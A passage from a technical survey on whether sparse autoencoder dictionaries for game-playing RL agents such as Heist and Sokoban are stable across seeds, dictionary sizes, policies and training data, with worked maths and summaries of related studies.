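The text also supplies exact labels for every connection, which would be the easiest advantage to reproduce. The program that builds Procgen levels sets the position of every wall and key, so a researcher could train decision trees on a Heist agent's latents in the same way. In the Heist study, editing one latent at a time revealed none that stood for a single key. Stan's SAE would also seem to fall short if one latent had to describe each connection completely, because its decision trees needed two. A decision tree could show whether the Heist latents identify the keys in combination.

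## Whether the dictionaries are stable across seeds, policies and data

Most of the results so far come from one SAE per network. If a second training run would have given different latents, a label such as "cheese" or "green key" describes that run as much as it describes the agent. A researcher can get a second dictionary by changing any of four things:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a mismatch would suggest |
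|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | Policy, activations, dictionary size | The activations allow several dictionaries that fit about equally well |
| The dictionary size | Policy, activations | The researcher's choice of size sets the level of detail |
| The policy (a later checkpoint or a retrained agent) | Game, SAE settings | The latents belong to one set of weights |
| The situations in the data | Policy, SAE settings | The latents reflect habits of the rollouts |

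Nearly all measurements of dictionary stability come from language models. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes five SAEs trained per layer on the Heist agent but reports no matching between them, and DuPlessie compared the Ms. Pac-Man SAEs only by their number of live latents.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 90 in another. To compare two dictionaries of $m$ latents, researchers scale every direction to length 1 and look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

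$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\top} b_{\pi(i)} .$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one. Suppose $a_1$ has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, while $a_2$ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1. Both are closest to $b_1$, but the best pairing matches $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for an average cosine of 0.825, compared with 0.5 for the other pairing.

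Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both lead to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. How much a given cosine means depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a latent that can choose from a whole dictionary of random directions does much better:

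| Dimensions | Latents to choose from | Typical cosine of a random pair | Typical best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 128 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 512 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An average match of 0.4 would be striking in a large language model, but it is not evidence of stability in the Heist agent's 32 channels. The 0.7 threshold still works in 32 dimensions, where only about one random latent in 2,700 would pass it. But if the activations fill only 8 of those dimensions, about 90% of random latents within those 8 would pass. Dictionaries from a small agent should therefore also be matched against random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations.

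### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They shared 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so another run may not find the same latent even if its label is clear.

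The overlap was greater for smaller dictionaries, longer training and SAEs with an L1 penalty, and lower for Top-K SAEs, especially with a high $K$. The Heist SAEs, with 128 latents and an L1 penalty, might therefore be fairly stable, and the Sokoban SAEs less so. This is a guess based on results from language models, and an SAE that merely copied the channels could also easily be stable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and roughly 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens. Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. With an L1 penalty and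 a similar number of active latents, only 0.3% were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

As a group, the unstable latents covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each SAE divided that region differently. For example, in a plane, one SAE might use three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might use three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two latents active, but the highest cosine similarity between latents from different sets is 0.5. A latent-by-latent comparison would therefore find no match, even though both SAEs had found the same plane.

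Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, the width of the Heist and Sokoban layers. Of 100 true features, 80 each had their own direction and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The distance or direction to a goal in a game could well occupy such a plane. A researcher who finds few matches should check whether the unmatched latents of one SAE can reconstruct those of the other before concluding that the SAEs captured different information.

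Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for Top-K SAEs on a language model. This need not contradict Paulo and Belrose, because partial matches also raise the average. If 60% of latents match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.57, the average is about 0.80, yet 40% fall below the 0.7 threshold.

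In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues' Top-K SAE recovered the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty. The lower score is probably close to chance, because the best of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions typically reaches about 0.68 before one-to-one matching lowers the average. The Top-K result is impressive, but the researchers gave the SAE the correct number of features and $K$, which nobody knows for a real agent.

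### New dictionary sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. In the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the 768-latent one. Adding such latents tended to improve the reconstruction, so they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Most of the others overlapped with latents the smaller SAE already had.

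A larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of coloured shapes, and Heist has the same structure, with keys and locks in three colours. Five latents could represent these objects, one for each colour and one each for "key" and "lock", with two active at a time. Six latents could represent each combination separately, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with six, so a dictionary with enough latents may have one for "blue key" and none for "key". Both sets of latents describe the objects accurately, but neither shows which representation the agent uses.

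Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a first one that had 49,152 latents. The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four active latents for each. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for the task.

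Dictionary size also affects how reliably a latent responds. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new text similar to the text that activated each latent, then checked whether the latent responded to it. The average response rate fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven types of SAE they tested. Of 1,347 latents with clear interpretations, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Dictionary size may also help explain the low recall of the Sokoban latents for the next move. Tian, Tian and Hu's test would be simpler in a game, where a program can generate a thousand new levels that contain a key.

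### Good scores from random directions

An SAE can do well on the usual tests while recovering few of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%.

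They then trained SAEs on real language models but restricted part of each SAE to random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. Successfully steering a model with a latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found one of the model's own features.

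Random directions should be even harder to beat in a small agent than in a language model. In the Heist layer, the nearest of 128 random directions to any given feature typically has a cosine of 0.44 with it, compared with about 0.09 for the 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions in one of Korznikov and colleagues' language models. An edit along that nearest direction would contain a good deal of the feature, so an SAE with its decoder fixed at random values would be a useful control for the Heist edits.

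The scores can also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six evaluations from a standard test suite for language-model SAEs. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. On one of those two, a perfect dictionary built from the true features of artificial data scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin trained four similar types of SAE with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the types. On several others, a different type scored best with each seed.

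Most of these evaluations need text, so they cannot be used on a game-playing agent. Scoring a latent against the known position of a key avoids several of their problems, but the scores can still vary between training runs. Retraining the Sokoban SAE with ten seeds and choosing the latents by a fixed rule each time would show whether the gaps between latents and channels are larger than that variation.

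### New checkpoints and retrained policies

A change of policy is harder to study because the directions no longer have the same coordinates. Channel 5 in one agent has no special connection with channel 5 in an agent trained from other starting weights, so the cosine between their SAEs' directions means nothing. Even between checkpoints of one agent, individual channels can change their roles, and the Heist author reports such drift. The comparison has to use what the latents respond to. If both policies process the same frames, one can correlate latent $i$ of SAE $A$ with latent $j$ of SAE $B$ over all frames $s$ and positions $p$,

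$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}\big(z^A_i(s,p),\; z^B_j(s,p)\big),$$

and apply the Hungarian algorithm to these correlations. The frames must be the same for both, or differences in where the agents go will look like differences in what they represent. Two SAEs trained on the same policy would give a ceiling, since two policies can hardly be expected to agree better than one policy agrees with itself.

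Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because it can leave part of a network inactive. Researchers call a unit dormant if its average activation is small compared with the average for its layer, as *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) defines it. For unit $i$ of $H$, with activation $h_i$, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k|} ,$$

and the unit is dormant if $s_i$ is below a small threshold such as 0.1.

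Recent work, including *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025), describes the same gradual loss of activity that earlier studies found in DQNs. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the share of dormant units rises in the part of large, fully connected agents that estimates value, but that large agents with many of their weights removed mostly avoid this. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats dormant units as part of a wider loss of the ability to learn from new data. An agent needs this ability because its data changes whenever its behaviour does.

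Units can also waste capacity by being active all the time. A ReLU unit that is always positive just passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. If many units do this, *Calibrated Partial Resets* explains, the layer loses rank, meaning that its activations vary in fewer independent directions than it has units. One way to measure this is the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k \sigma_k},$$

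where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of centred activations. A 32-channel layer that varies equally in 8 directions and not at all in the others has an effective rank of 8.

Low rank would make an SAE's results harder to trust. It raises the agreement expected by chance between dictionaries, as the 8-dimensional row of the table shows, and allows more ways to divide the same region into features. Two retrained agents could also keep different numbers of useful directions, so their dictionaries might differ even if the agents play equally well. The SAE studies do not report rank or dormant units, so it is unknown whether this applies to the agents in Heist, Maze or Sokoban. Both measures are simple to compute from the activations used to train the SAE.

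In a convolutional layer, the dormancy score can label an important channel dormant because it averages over positions. A channel that is 1 at the one position in 64 that holds a key, and 0 elsewhere, has an average of about 0.016. If the layer's average is 0.2, the channel's score is 0.08 and it counts as dormant, although it may be the most important one in the layer. Using each channel's highest value per frame instead of its average would avoid this mistake.

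### Situations chosen by the policy

An agent's SAE usually learns from the agent's own rollouts, whereas a language model's SAE usually learns from human-written text. In the agent's rollouts, features that are separate in the game often occur together. In Heist, for example, the blue key's absence often coincides with a late stage of the episode.

The L1 penalty favours merging two features that always occur together, as with the cheese and its corner, and it can do so even when they sometimes occur apart. Suppose again that two features have value 1 and directions at right angles. Of the cases where at least one is present, both are present in a share $1-q$ and only one in the remaining share $q$. With one latent per feature, the L1 penalty is 2 when both are present and 1 otherwise, for an average of

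$$2(1-q) + q = 2 - q .$$

Now add a third latent that points halfway between the two and represents the cases with both. Its value there is √2, so the average falls to

$$q + \sqrt{2}\,(1-q) .$$

The reconstruction is perfect either way. An encoder can do this exactly, with the merged latent active only when both features are present and each of the others active only when its feature is alone. The latent for the absent key then misses every case in which the key's absence coincides with a late stage:

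| Share of cases with only one feature ($q$) | Penalty with two latents | Penalty with a merged latent added | Recall of each single-feature latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.21 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 82% |

At $q$ = 0.1, the merged latent lowers the penalty by 28%, and a latent that stands for the absent key alone detects only one case in 19. At $q$ = 0.9, the merged latent lowers the penalty by about 5%, and other uses for the spare latent may well be worth more. Top-K training creates a similar incentive.

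New seeds would not reveal this problem because training favors merging in every run. The merged latent could reappear each time and look like a reliable finding. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who made language-model SAEs more consistent across seeds by training them on text the model had written. If the same holds for RL agents, training on data from an agent's own play may give dictionaries that are more stable but still tied to that agent's habits.

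Song and colleagues' theoretical case for optimism also depends on varied data. They use a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary if the data contains a suitable set of $K\binom{m}{K}^2$ combinations of active latents, where $\binom{m}{K}$ is the number of ways to choose $K$ latents from $m$. For 128 latents with three active, that is about 350 billion. The condition is far stricter than necessary, since their test succeeded with 50,000 examples where the formula gives 940,800. But their examples combined features at random, and many of the possible combinations never occur under a competent policy.

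### Small datasets in a robot study

A robot study offers the closest evidence on how the choice of situations affects a dictionary. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained SAEs on vision-language-action models, which are large robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction. They labelled 15 latents from each of two datasets as general and 15 as memorised, meaning tied to particular episodes or scenes. A classifier trained on these labels then sorted the rest, using measures such as the share of episodes in which a latent was ever active:

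| Robot controller and data | Episodes | Tasks | Live latents | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 428 | 10 | 1,775 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 1,693 | 40 | 2,044 | 98.4% |
| π0.5, DROID sample | 2,000 | 1,545 | 2,046 | 94.9% |

The figures are for one layer of each controller. Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied data leads to more general latents. This trend is plausible and agrees with Hilton and colleagues' diversity hypothesis for CoinRun. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the classifiers learned from only 30 examples each and the DROID figure comes from a different classifier.

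The comparison also changes two things at once, because both the controller trained on DROID and its SAE learned from more varied data. The memorised latents could come from either. Training SAEs on both datasets with the same controller would help to separate the two. The number of latents may also have contributed. Each SAE had at least one live latent per episode, and more than four per episode for LIBERO-Goal, so it had enough to give every episode its own. An SAE with 128 latents and thousands of Heist levels would not, which is one advantage of a small dictionary. Swann and colleagues chose not to expand the dictionary beyond the layer's width because larger ones had many more dead latents.

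Some of the general latents affected behaviour. Increasing one that was active just before a grasp made the robot hover over the object without picking it up. The researchers trained seven SAEs with different seeds and found that the most active latents in an example episode reappeared with similar timing. This suggests that those latents are stable across seeds, but the researchers report no matching score for the whole dictionary.

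### Changing the situations

For a game-playing agent, the researcher can change the data directly, most precisely by editing levels. In Heist, one could start an episode with the blue key and its lock already gone, or place the agent deep in the maze with every key still there. Levels that cover all four combinations of "key gone" and "late stage" equally often would give $q$ = 2/3, because two of the three cases with at least one feature have only one. This cuts the saving from a merged latent to a third of what it would be if the two features always coincided. Reducing it further would require more cases with only one feature than an even balance provides.

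The policy has not encountered the edited levels in training, so its activations there may not resemble those in normal play. One check is whether it finishes them about as often as ordinary levels. Another is to train a separate SAE on each kind of level and test each SAE on both kinds. A latent that appears only with the edited levels may represent a distinction the agent can make but seldom needs, or an unusual reaction to an unfamiliar screen. Patching that latent in ordinary levels would help distinguish these two explanations.

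Random starts are easier to arrange. The agent begins at a random square, or after a random number of random moves, so it passes through dead ends it would normally avoid. This separates the agent's position from its progress through the level, but it barely changes the order in which the agent collects the keys, because the locks enforce that order.

A third option is to let other policies choose the moves. An early checkpoint, a random agent and a script could each play a share of the episodes while a researcher records the studied policy's activations on the resulting frames. This is simple for the Maze and Heist agents, whose activations depend only on the current frame. The Sokoban agent also carries a hidden state, so it would have to process each episode from its first frame. Its hidden state might then contain a plan that the other policy keeps interrupting, which would be a new source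 of unusual activations.

All of this takes little compute for a small agent, because its SAEs are small too. Training ten seeds at three sizes on each of four datasets takes 120 short runs. With the policy fixed, those runs would separate the effects of seed, size and data. Repeating them on a few retrained agents would also measure the effect of the policy.
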